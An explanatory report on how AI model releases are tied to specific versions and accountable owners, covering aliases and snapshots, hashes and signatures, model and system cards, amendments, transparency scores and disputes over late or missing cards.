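# Release certificates for AI models: tying a specific version to an accountable owner

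## What ties a model release to someone responsible for it

A release certificate is a record that links one version of an AI model to claims about that version and to a party who must answer for it. No standard document of this kind exists. The term covers several things that each serve part of this purpose: model cards and system cards that developers publish with their models, approvals that companies keep internally, documents that some laws require them to publish or sign, and cryptographic signatures that some of them attach to model files.

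When the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) consulted on AI accountability, the accounting firm PwC named "the lack of a standard accountability reporting framework" among the greatest barriers, according to NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024). NTIA added that published cards varied so much in breadth and depth that readers struggled to compare models, or to tell whether a developer had withheld a detail or never known it.

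### The four-part test

A complete certificate would need:

1. an identifier that picks out exactly one version of the model;
2. claims about that version, such as test results, intended uses and known limits;
3. a party who answers for the release;
4. a binding between the identifier, the claims and the party that an outsider can check.

Many documents contain an identifier, some claims and a company name, but far fewer bind them together. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) offers a scheme for scoring the summaries that EU law requires from providers of general-purpose models. Its checks include whether each identifier points to a single specific model, whether a reader can trace the provider's name to an individual organisation, and whether the contact details go beyond a generic address. A summary could pass all of these checks and still rest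 entirely on the provider's word. *AIBoMGen* (2026), which proposes signed inventories of what went into a model's training, argues that without cryptographic checks or outside oversight, model cards also remain self-declared statements.

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model. Seven of the nine published quantitative safety results. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request was the model in the safety report. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported results under the names gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while customers could call dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The system card did not show which names corresponded to which versions.

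The binding matters most to people such as researchers and injured patients, who usually have no contract that would let them sue the company over a false statement. A business customer with such a contract may be content with the company's word.

### What "version" can mean

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the learned numbers that turn an input into an output. Anyone who has the files containing the weights can copy, run or alter the model. A snapshot is a version that the provider promises not to change, usually identified by a date or number. An alias is a stable name that the provider can later point to a different snapshot. Users interact with a served system, which consists of the weights, the standing instructions that precede each conversation (the system prompt), the filters on inputs and outputs, the routing that determines which model handles a request, and the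 numerical precision of the stored weights.

A model's name is a poor guide to which version it refers to. In Anthropic's older scheme, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the snapshot claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. From the next generation on, names like claude-sonnet-4-6 refer to fixed snapshots, although they have the same format as the old aliases. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* includes a correction for customers who assume they are still aliases. OpenAI's chat-latest openly refers to different snapshots over time. The company's *Changelog* (2026) first lists it on 5 May 2026, with further snapshots on 28 May, 24 June and 6 August. Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases of DeepSeek's deepseek-chat in nineteen months. If someone ran a safety test on deepseek-chat at the start of that period, the result may have been sound, but the name no longer refers to the version they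 tested.

A served system can change even when its weights do not. Anthropic promises that the weights behind a model identifier stay constant, but warns that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the procedure that picks each next piece of text) can still change and occasionally alter behaviour slightly. On 13 March 2026 OpenAI fixed a bug in how GPT-5.4 handled images, without changing the model's name, and told customers that some uses might improve. Some changes of this sort are harmless and would not call for a new certificate, such as when OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster a few weeks earlier without changing its weights. A looser safety filter would call for one, but a provider could introduce it under the same name and with the same weights.

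"We tested this version" can refer to a set of weights, a snapshot, whatever an alias pointed to that day, or a whole served system. People are harmed through served systems, which are also the hardest to identify. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) surveyed 27 platforms for agents, which are models given tools and instructions to carry out tasks. Sixteen of them default to a numbered or named version of the agent's configuration, with a pointer that can be moved to another version. Even when a platform calls a version immutable, parts of it can still change. On Google's Vertex AI, an agent revision stores only the addresses of some components, so the content can change while the addresses stay fixed. By default, none of the 27 platforms computes the identifier from the content of the full configuration, as a hash would.

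### Hashes and signatures

Unlike a version number, which somebody assigns, a hash is computed from the file itself. A program reads every byte and produces a short string of fixed length, and anyone who runs the same program on the same file gets the same string. *FIPS PUB 180*, the hashing standard of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), states that any change to the input will very probably give a different hash. Finding two different inputs with the same hash is also computationally infeasible. A hash is therefore an excellent identifier for a set of weights, but it contains no information about who made them or how well they work.

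The hosting company Replicate already identifies each deployment by a hash of its content, which Abraham and Bucknall rate as the strongest link to a fixed version they found. They argue that an evaluator who records the hash can later verify that the served model is bit-for-bit identical to the tested one. That holds fully only if the evaluator can obtain the files and recompute the hash. A customer who sees only the model's answers still relies on the host to run the files it names.

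A digital signature adds evidence of a file's source. The signer keeps a private key secret, publishes a matching public key, and uses the private key to sign the file's hash. Anyone can then use the public key to check that the signature was made with the matching private key and that the file has not changed since. NIST's *digital signature* entry describes this as verifying origin and integrity.

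"Origin" here has a narrow sense, since NIST traces signed data only to "a specific entity in possession of the private key". In a large company, that entity could be an automated build server that signs whatever the engineers feed into it, so linking the key to someone who answers for the release requires another record. A signature also doesn't make a claim true, because a firm can sign a false test result as easily as an honest one. *Signing ML Artifacts* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2026) argues that signatures help readers later, because anyone who catches a false claim knows whose claims to trust less in future.

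### Who the owner is

An accountable owner can be a legal entity, an office-holder or a named person. A company can pay damages and outlasts its staff, but an investigator who wants to know why it released a model has to find the people who decided. An office-holder, such as a chief technology officer, has authority over the release, but someone else may hold the office by the time anyone asks. A named person can describe the evidence they saw, but can also become a scapegoat for a decision that others forced on them, which is one reason to record the office and the company as well.

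The EU's AI Act allows a model's provider to be a company rather than a named person. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as a natural or legal person, public authority or other body that develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or commissions one, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, auditors may look for formal sign-off by leaders such as the chief technology officer or chief risk officer, but this sign-off covers the company's policies on model assurance, not a specific release.

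Several companies may also handle the same model. The developer trains it, and the provider, often the same firm, offers it under its own name. A host runs it on its own computers and sells access, and a deployer, such as a bank or hospital, uses it for its own work. The AI Act defines "provider" and "deployer" but doesn't define "host" separately. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a developer that places a general-purpose model on the market remains its provider even if it uploads the model to another party's repository.

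Whether the developer or the deployer should answer for a model is disputed. Those who favour the developer point out that it made the decisive early choices and knows things about the model that nobody downstream can learn. The Center for Data Innovation took the opposite view in the US consultation, arguing that regulators should focus on the operators who put algorithms to use, because their decisions matter most for society. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) favours holding both accountable, partly because a deployer who trains a model further becomes a developer too. That seems right as policy, but it means that a single record naming one owner will often not be enough.

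Authorship, approval and liability can also belong to different parties. Engineers build the model and write its card, an executive approves the release, and the company bears the legal consequences. Legal duty can then pass to another company without any change in authorship. The European Commission's *Article 25* page explains how this works for high-risk systems under the AI Act. A third party becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or turns an ordinary system to a high-risk purpose. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system, but it must still hand over technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give technical access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use from the start. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, notes that EU lawmakers have postponed compliance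 with the high-risk rules to late 2027 or 2028.

### A hospital example

Suppose a firm called Calder trains a general-purpose model and publishes the weights as Calder-7. The accompanying model card lists 96% accuracy at extracting drug names from clinical letters. Calder's chief technology officer approves the release. A host called Millrace downloads the weights and compresses them from 16 bits per number to 4, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Millrace sells access under the name "calder-7". A hospital writes its own system prompt and uses the service to summarise referral letters. In June a summary omits a patient's blood thinner, and the patient bleeds badly in surgery.

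The firms are invented, but hosts do compress models, which is known as quantization. *compar:IA* (2026), the French government's site for comparing models, warns that some hosts may serve lower-precision versions without explicitly disclosing it. In a small test, *DiFR* (2025) compared several hosts' copies of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with a reference copy, using about half a million tokens (short pieces of text) from each host. The results varied substantially. One host's output was consistent with the 8-bit format it advertised, while three others diverged further from the reference. Heavy compression could explain that, but so could an innocent difference, such as a different template for laying out the conversation.

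An investigator at the hospital would have to ask:

| Question | Element that answers it |
|---|---|
| Did Calder's original weights or Millrace's compressed copy produce the summary? | Identifier |
| Which system prompt, filters and settings were running that day? | Identifier (for the whole served system) |
| What had anyone claimed about the model's accuracy on drug names? | Claims |
| Did the 96% come from tests on the compressed copy? | Binding (claims to version) |
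| Which company answers for the compressed copy, and which for its use on patients? | Accountable party |
| Who approved each step, and on what evidence? | Accountable party, with claims |
| Can the investigator confirm all this without relying on the three organisations' word? | Binding |

Calder's card may be accurate but of little use, because the 96% applies to weights that the hospital never used. If Calder signed its files, the signature will not match Millrace's copy, which shows that the files differ but not that compression caused the model to omit the blood thinner. Millrace would have to supply its own record. Sharif has proposed a signed statement that ties a compressed model to its original, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, but the draft is an individual proposal and not an adopted standard.

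Responsibility is also unclear. Calder's technology officer approved the original weights and knew nothing of the hospital. The hospital chose the use, and if that use counts as high-risk, the hospital may become the provider once the high-risk rules apply. Millrace altered the model and published no claims. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) acknowledges that it is not always clear who must comply after such a change. Its main scenario is a modification that uses a third of the original model's training computation, and compression needs only a tiny fraction of that. The compression may have caused the failure, but it could be too small a change to shift the legal duties.

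Even good records for a single model can also fail to show the cause of a problem. Schnurr describes a hospital that chains together four AI systems from different vendors. One vendor recalibrates its surgical risk model on more recent patients, which improves its accuracy for the elderly. The update falls within a plan that the vendor declared in advance. Another vendor's alarm system sets its thresholds from those risk scores, so it may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Its certificate would still list the correct version and vendor. To find the fault, an investigator would need a reason to request the risk model's record as well.

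## What model cards and system cards say about version and owner

An investigator in the hospital case would probably start with Calder's model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the format as a record of one or two pages that developers would publish with each trained model. The paper was a response to failures discovered only after systems were in use, such as commercial face recognition that made more errors on darker-skinned women. Most of the card therefore covers how well a model works for different groups of people. The card starts with a "Model Details" section, which lists the developer and version along with the model's type, training, licence and citation.

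The paper includes two example model cards, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that scores how toxic a comment is.

| Field | Reason for including it | Smile detector's card | Toxicity model's card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | To reveal possible conflicts of interest and how development went | "Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto" | Jigsaw |
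| Date | To indicate which techniques and data were available | 2018 | 2017 |
| Version | To match known bugs to versions, compare models and check for a newer release | v1 | None under Model Details; the charts cover versions 1 and 5 |
| Contact | To let readers ask for more information | None | None |

The developer field can name either a person or an organisation, and it does not record who approved the release. Mitchell and colleagues also allowed companies to leave out sensitive details. Yet they hoped that people affected by a model could use its card to "pursue remedies". Someone harmed by the smile detector would learn from its card the names of two large institutions, but not which one to contact.

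The toxicity card is a good argument for recording the version. Version 1 performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". Version 5 was more even-handed, after its developers worked to reduce the bias. A claim of fairness could therefore be true of version 5 but false of version 1, although they share a name and the card gives one date for both. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that developers should update the card with each new release, but conceded that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it.

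Later writers have read more accountability into the developer field. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) paraphrases it as "responsible parties". *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) instructs language models writing cards to identify the people or organisation "responsible for the development of the model". Even with that wording, a developer can fill in the field correctly without mentioning who decided to release the model.

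### From models to systems

A system card covers a model as people use it, including the filters and other safeguards around it. It is also much longer than the record that Mitchell and colleagues had in mind. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards for *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* and found that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words.

When a card describes a system, "version" has to cover more than the weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic kept this arrangement in the next release, in November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that both have the same underlying model, and invites organisations with beneficial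 uses in cybersecurity or biomedicine to apply for Mythos. The two names therefore identify different sets of safeguards, which a hash of the weights could not distinguish.

Anthropic also changed the safeguards on the earlier Claude Fable 5 without renaming it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that release is dated 9 June 2026 and lists changes from 11 June. Some of them concern revised safeguards around the development of frontier language models. According to the list, the system can fall back to an Opus model under these safeguards, so a customer who requests Fable 5 may get an answer from a different Claude model. Anthropic also deleted a footnote about the alignment of models with the old safeguards because it was no longer relevant, though it could still matter to someone investigating what Fable 5 did in its first two days.

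Test results in a single card can apply to different versions of the system. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the main tests of how the model handles harmful requests use the model without its system-level safeguards, while the tests for users under 18 have the protections for that age group switched on. Both choices are reasonable, since tests without safeguards show how the model itself behaves and tests with them come closer to what a teenager would encounter. But anyone quoting a score for "GPT-6 Astra" needs to say which setup produced it.

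The names are even less reliable where the same card compares Astra with older models. OpenAI warns that the scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. If GPT-5.6 Sol's score in the Astra card differs from the score in Sol's own card, OpenAI may have updated Sol or changed the test or the grader, or the difference may be random variation.

Sometimes the only identifier is a date. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 so that it would respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) refers to the comparison model as the "August 15 version". The dates show which version came first, and a user who knows when a conversation took place can probably work out which version answered. But the addendum did not appear until 27 October, so people used the new version for more than three weeks before OpenAI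 published its safety results in a card.

### Three companies' cards

The table compares the opening pages of three cards from 2026, where a reader would look for the version and the owner. The cards are OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra (PDF edition), Anthropic's for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026).

| Field | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
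|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Product name | Two product names for one model | Product name |
| Dated snapshot | None on the title page | None on the title page | None on the opening page |
| Party named | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
| Individual named as responsible | None on the title page | None on the title page | None on the opening page |
| Date | 3 September 2026 | 1 September 2026 | February 2026, with no day |
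| Change log | Six entries at the front of the web edition | None before the summary in the 1 September edition | None on the opening page; a notice that the card may change |
| Contact route | None on the title page | The company's general website | Google DeepMind's site, for a list of cards |

All three cards make the company and the approximate date easy to find. None begins with an identifier that a customer could copy into a request to the model, and none lists a responsible person beside the company's name. Mitchell and colleagues' contact field has mostly become a pointer to a website. The footer of OpenAI's web page for its GPT-5.2 card links to the help centre and the sales team, but these are general services and not a way to reach whoever is responsible for the card.

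Each company has since released newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), released on 17 November, covers both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol and has a separate page for its change log. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work, so readers have to check which model each result belongs to. According to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a page on a software listing site, developers use the name gpt-6.2-astra to call the larger model. The name has no date, so it could be an alias or a fixed snapshot.

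Google DeepMind also groups some models in its index, *Model cards*, where one entry for Gemini 3.8 Audio covers four variants, while Gemini 4 Argon has its own entry. Because a card can cover one model, several models, or several configurations of one model, a link to a card does not reliably identify a specific version.

### How companies amend their cards

OpenAI's change log for GPT-6 Astra has six entries from three days in September 2026. On 9 September the company clarified how its alignment tests related to the model's training, and revised a section on models that reason about how they will be graded. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, because it had run the evaluations with the wrong configuration. The incorrect scores had been public for nineteen days. That day it also added an appendix on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6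 Luna, and a note that it had updated some of its alignment tests. A week later it added an appendix on dots, a line of always-on agents that use Astra.

The log is useful because it separates corrections to the card from additions to what the card covers. The HealthBench entry gives the date and reason for the change, so someone who relied on the old scores can tell that the test was at fault and not the model. But the log only summarises the changes, so a reader would need a saved copy of the earlier card to see an old score.

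Other changes go into separate documents. OpenAI covered GPT-5.2 in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, dated 11 December 2025, which introduces the names gpt-5.2-instant and gpt-5.2-thinking. The update describes the approach to safety as "largely the same" as in the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which date from August and November. A reader who wants the full account has to read all three documents and work out what changed.

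OpenAI has used several of these methods for the GPT-6 series, all within eleven weeks:

- On 3 September 2026 it published the GPT-6 Astra card.
- On 22 September it added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to that card as an appendix.
- On 7 October it published a separate document on Sol and Luna, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), with the subtitle "October 2026 update".
- On 26 October it documented another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).
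- On 30 October came OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model that it tested on medicinal chemistry and genomics.
- On 17 November it started afresh with the GPT-6.2 card.

Addenda save OpenAI from repeating hundreds of unchanged paragraphs, show which models are related, and leave the original claims in place with their original date. But they also spread the record for one model across several places. Anyone checking GPT-6 Sol in late October would have needed both the October update and the September appendix to another model's card. An addendum would work better as a certificate if it listed which earlier results still applied and which tests the company had rerun.

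Anthropic's list of changes for Fable 5 shows how easily a result can be attached to the wrong version. Figures in three sections were labeled "Mythos" instead of "Fable", so for two days readers could have credited results to a configuration with different safeguards. Anthropic also corrected the setting at which Fable 5 had done best on Vending-Bench, one of its capability tests, from "max effort" to "high effort". Anthropic fixed these small mistakes quickly, but an outsider would have struggled to spot either. Anthropic's later cards may also depend on earlier ones. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the newest card's update on alignment risk a "delta", meaning a set of changes from a previous assessment.

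Google's index gives much less information. Its single column for the "published or updated date" labels every date "Updated", as in "Updated 13 October 2026" for Gemini 4 Argon. It gives no earlier dates or reasons for updates, so readers can't tell whether or how often Google has revised a card. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card says Google DeepMind may add new evaluations "as the model is improved or revised", so the card could come to describe a later version than the one Google first tested.

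Outsiders can keep their own record of these edits. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' published documents, stores a hash of each version of OpenAI's GPT-5 card page. It doesn't need OpenAI's cooperation because the page is public. On 5 September 2026, more than a year after the card first appeared, it recorded a new version in which OpenAI had changed only some links. The hash shows that the page changed but not whether the change matters, so ConductAtlas adds a short description and a severity rating. However, the hash identifies only the document, not the model it describes.

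### Cards for open models

Thousands of developers publish models whose weights anyone can download. Many use Hugging Face, a website where each model has its own repository and can have its own card. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the site as it stood on 1 October 2022. Of 74,970 repositories, 32,111 (about 43%) had a card, and those with a card accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

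The researchers then used keywords to detect which of the usual sections each card contained. For example, a mention of CO2 counted as a section on environmental impact. The results therefore measure whether a section was present, not its quality.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
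| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers were much more likely to describe how they trained a model than how well it worked or where it failed. The study also checked for sections on uses and on how to get started, but it did not count how many cards named a developer, a version or a contact. It therefore doesn't show how often open models met even Mitchell and colleagues' modest standard for these fields.

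These figures are now more than four years old. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) gives newer figures, but for only 100 Hugging Face cards. More than 90% of them covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, and roughly 60% covered uses that the developer considered out of scope. Only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how a model's inner workings produce its answers. Cards may well have become fuller since 2022, but the rise in evaluation coverage from 15% to over 90% can't show by how much, because the two studies used different samples and categories.

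Liang and colleagues also found signs that a card's text can be a poor guide to who is behind the model. Automated model-building tools appeared to have written 542 of the 639 sections on environmental impact, using standard wording. For an experiment on whether cards affect downloads, a Hugging Face employee wrote new cards for 42 popular models, spending an average of 40 minutes on each, but had not necessarily helped build or release any of them. A tool could fill in a version number as easily as an emissions figure, but it could name the person who approved a release only if somebody had already recorded that.

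Copied model cards also make it harder to tell who is accountable for a model. *Gemma 4 31B*, Google DeepMind's card for one of its open models, lists the authors as "Google DeepMind". The card in Born, a repository belonging to the Hugging Face account AEDXX, uses the text for another Gemma 4 model and lists the same authors. Google may well have written the text and trained the original model, but AEDXX controls the repository. A copied card looks the same whether or not the uploader has altered the weights, so the company it names may not be the one that should answer for the files.

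### Whether a company's name is enough

One could object that a card needs only the company's name, since a company can pay damages and outlasts its staff. If a dispute goes to court, the injured party may be able to demand internal documents, which would contain far more detail than any card. Publishing individuals' names would expose them to harassment and could make them scapegoats.

A card that reliably names the company is mostly enough for someone who only wants compensation. It tells them whom to approach, and adding an executive's name would not increase what the company could pay. But the copied Gemma card shows why the company named must be the one that supplied the files.

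The company's name does not show who decided to release the model or what evidence they had. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and corrected its HealthBench scores on 22 September. Whoever approved the release may have relied on the incorrect scores, seen different ones, or given the health results little weight. OpenAI is accountable in each case, but what it needs to change depends on what happened. It needs a better check on test results before approval if the scores influenced the decision, or a change in what its decision-makers read if nobody looked at them. The change log shows that the published scores were wrong, but not what part they played in the decision.

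The Astra card describes some of OpenAI's internal process. Before wider use inside the company, Astra models had to pass alignment tests that could block their deployment, then go through a period of restricted use. This is more informative than a company name alone because it shows that a decision point existed. The description does not identify an office that judges whether a model has passed, or the evidence that office had for Astra.

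Court proceedings can fill some of these gaps, but only after someone has been harmed, found a lawyer and built a case strong enough to proceed. They also depend on the company having kept a record of the decision. They come too late for a hospital, which needs the information when it is choosing a model.

The worry about scapegoats is a good reason not to publish every engineer's name, but a weaker reason to leave out the office that approved the release, the date of approval and the edition of the test results that the office-holder saw. A card could include these details without naming a private individual, and the company could keep the office-holder's name in its own files for investigators. The details would add only a few lines to the Model Details section of Mitchell and colleagues' format.

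## What published cards have achieved

Even a card that doesn't name the office that approved the release may help people choose a model, or give critics something to ask for when a model has none. Researchers know much less about these effects than about what cards contain. One experiment tracked downloads after models gained better cards. Most other evidence comes from cases where a card, or the lack of one, seems to have made a difference.

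### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores the companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), gives 13 companies a score out of 100, based on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model and its release; and 36 cover its use and effects. A few would belong in any release certificate, namely those on whether the company discloses a versioning protocol, a change log, and the quantization (compression) of the model it serves through its main channels.

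The researchers asked 23 companies to submit reports on their own practices, and seven did. They gathered public information on six others, with some help from an AI agent whose findings they checked by hand. The mean score was 40.69.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
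| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, training computation, and the use and economic effects of their models. They were more open about test results, but often gave too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorised answers.

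The mean was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Much of the drop since then may come from changes in the index itself. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the index, the team rewrote the indicators for this edition and made several harder to satisfy. It also added four companies, all of which scored below average. Without those four, the mean would be about 49.

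Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it ranked near the top both times. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

The 2024 edition is better evidence that asking for a standard document can bring out new facts. That year the team required companies to submit reports for the first time, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Several revealed for the first time how much computation they had used in training. This measured effect came from the index, not from model cards. A company can earn points for facts that appear only in its report to the index team, so a high score doesn't guarantee a good card. The scores also describe models that companies have since replaced. Stanford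 CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and xAI's Grok 3 among those scored.

### An experiment with downloads

On Hugging Face, models with cards account for most downloads. Cards may attract users, or developers may be more likely to write cards for models that are already popular. To separate the two explanations, Liang and colleagues added cards to existing models and tracked their downloads.

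The researchers chose 42 models from the 5,000 most downloaded on the site, all created in 2021 or 2022. Each had either no card or one of at most 100 words. The new cards averaged 597 words. They uploaded these in two batches in November 2022 and compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. As a control group, they randomly selected 92 similar models and left their cards unchanged.

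The researchers used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in downloads among the comparison models from the change among the models with new cards. A site-wide rise in downloads should affect both groups equally, so the subtraction removes it. The researchers first divided each model's downloads by its earlier average so that a few very popular models would not dominate the result.

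| Cards uploaded | Models with new cards | Change in their downloads (95% confidence interval) | Change for comparison models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week of 7 November | 26 | +2.2% (−1.5% to +5.9%) | +2.4% (+0.5% to +4.4%) |
| Week of 14 November | 16 | +29.0% (+10.6% to +47.5%) | No significant change |

In the larger batch, the models with new cards did no better than the others. In the smaller batch they did much better, but the interval is wide, and with only 16 models, a surge in downloads of two or three could account for much of the increase. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. This explanation is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and a holiday should also have reduced downloads of the comparison models.

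The experiment therefore gives weak evidence that a detailed card attracts users. Even strong evidence of that would not show whether those users chose well. A card that explains how to run a model will probably increase downloads, but a frank account of the model's failures might rightly reduce them. The hospital in the Calder case, for example, could have benefited most from a card that led it to choose another model.

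### Late and missing cards

In 2017 no journalist would have reported that a model had no card, because the format did not exist. By 2025 a missing card was news. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March of that year, saying it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published no card with it. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, compared this with three promises that Google had made:

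- At the White House in July 2023, it agreed to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the current state of the art.
- Under a voluntary G7 code that October, it agreed to report publicly on its systems' capabilities and limitations.
- At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it agreed to be open about its risk assessments and to explain how outsiders such as governments took part in them.

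On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later the report had not appeared. The spokesperson did not answer questions about whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated the model.

Google published a card about three weeks after releasing Gemini 2.5. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, describes it as a simplified six-page document. On 28 April Google updated it with a 17-page version that included results from specific evaluations and mentioned outside testers without naming them. A longer report seems to have followed in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". Google replied that it was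 honouring its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute had been among the model's testers.

By the end of August, outsiders had a card, a longer report and the name of one tester, none of which had been public in early April. It is unclear how much of this the critics achieved. Google had promised a report before the first article appeared, so some version would probably have come out anyway. The tester's name is the most likely to have resulted from their pressure, since Google did not answer the question in April and gave the name only when it responded to the letter.

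It is also less clear than the headlines suggest that Google broke its word, because the passages that Nolan and Kahn quote from the pledges set no deadline, and Google had described the March release as a "preview". The lawmakers' requests would have closed these gaps. They asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, to commit to a timetable for its safety reports, and to name all outside testers and the dates of their tests. A fixed deadline would have mattered to anyone who relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro in its first three weeks, when it had no card.

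OpenAI gave a different reason for launching GPT-4.1 without a card on 14 April 2025. In a TechCrunch report excerpted on AllSides (2025), a news aggregator, an OpenAI spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model". According to Nolan, OpenAI argued that its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks.

This is a fair defence against the White House pledge, which covered only models that advanced the state of the art, but it is a poor reason to release a model without a record. OpenAI promoted GPT-4.1 for programming, so it presumably expected customers to build on it. If their software failed, they would need to know which version they had used and what OpenAI had found in its tests, regardless of how the model ranked against o3. The defence also lets each developer decide which of its own models need a card.

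A month after the launch, OpenAI opened a Safety Evaluations Hub, a website with test results for several models. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* lists GPT-4.1 among them. OpenAI described the results as "a subset" of its safety results and said it would update them periodically. Customers could see some results for GPT-4.1, although OpenAI had still not written a card for it. OpenAI may have planned the site before the complaints began, so the site isn't good evidence that the complaints worked.

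Critics also complained that OpenAI published the system card for Deep Research, its tool for long research tasks, weeks after launch, and that Meta's card for Llama 4 was too short and lacked detail. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Nolan and Kahn that if companies kept missing their own commitments, lawmakers would have to impose requirements those companies "can't shirk". California and the EU have since made some disclosures mandatory.

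Disclosure spread to at least one reluctant company. Campsie and colleagues report that xAI's Grok 4.6, released in 2026, was the first Grok model with an extensive card. Embarrassment over the company's score in the transparency index could have prompted this, as could new laws, customers' demands or its rivals' example.

Publishing a card also lets a company correct it in public, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores. If OpenAI had sent the correction only to its customers, other people might have kept repeating the old scores.

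### A card for a child-safety tool

The clearest account of what a card lets outsiders do concerns a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse. OpenAI (2026) published the classifier's model card on 16 November 2026. Online platforms have long compared uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. A classifier can also flag new images, which have no fingerprint on file. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls the card the first for any classifier of this type. ROOST makes Coop, free software that platforms can use to run the classifier, review the images it flags and report them to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

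A card is unusually valuable here because possessing the images is a crime in most countries, so a platform can hardly run its own tests. OpenAI trained and evaluated the classifier on restricted data from past cases through a partnership with the National Center. Because of the same laws, few outsiders could check OpenAI's figures.

Some of those figures are bad. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that the classifier's main signal detected about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI with making the gap visible and say it should now investigate the causes and demonstrate improvement. They suspect that other classifiers have similar gaps, but the makers of those classifiers publish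 no cards, so nobody can compare them.

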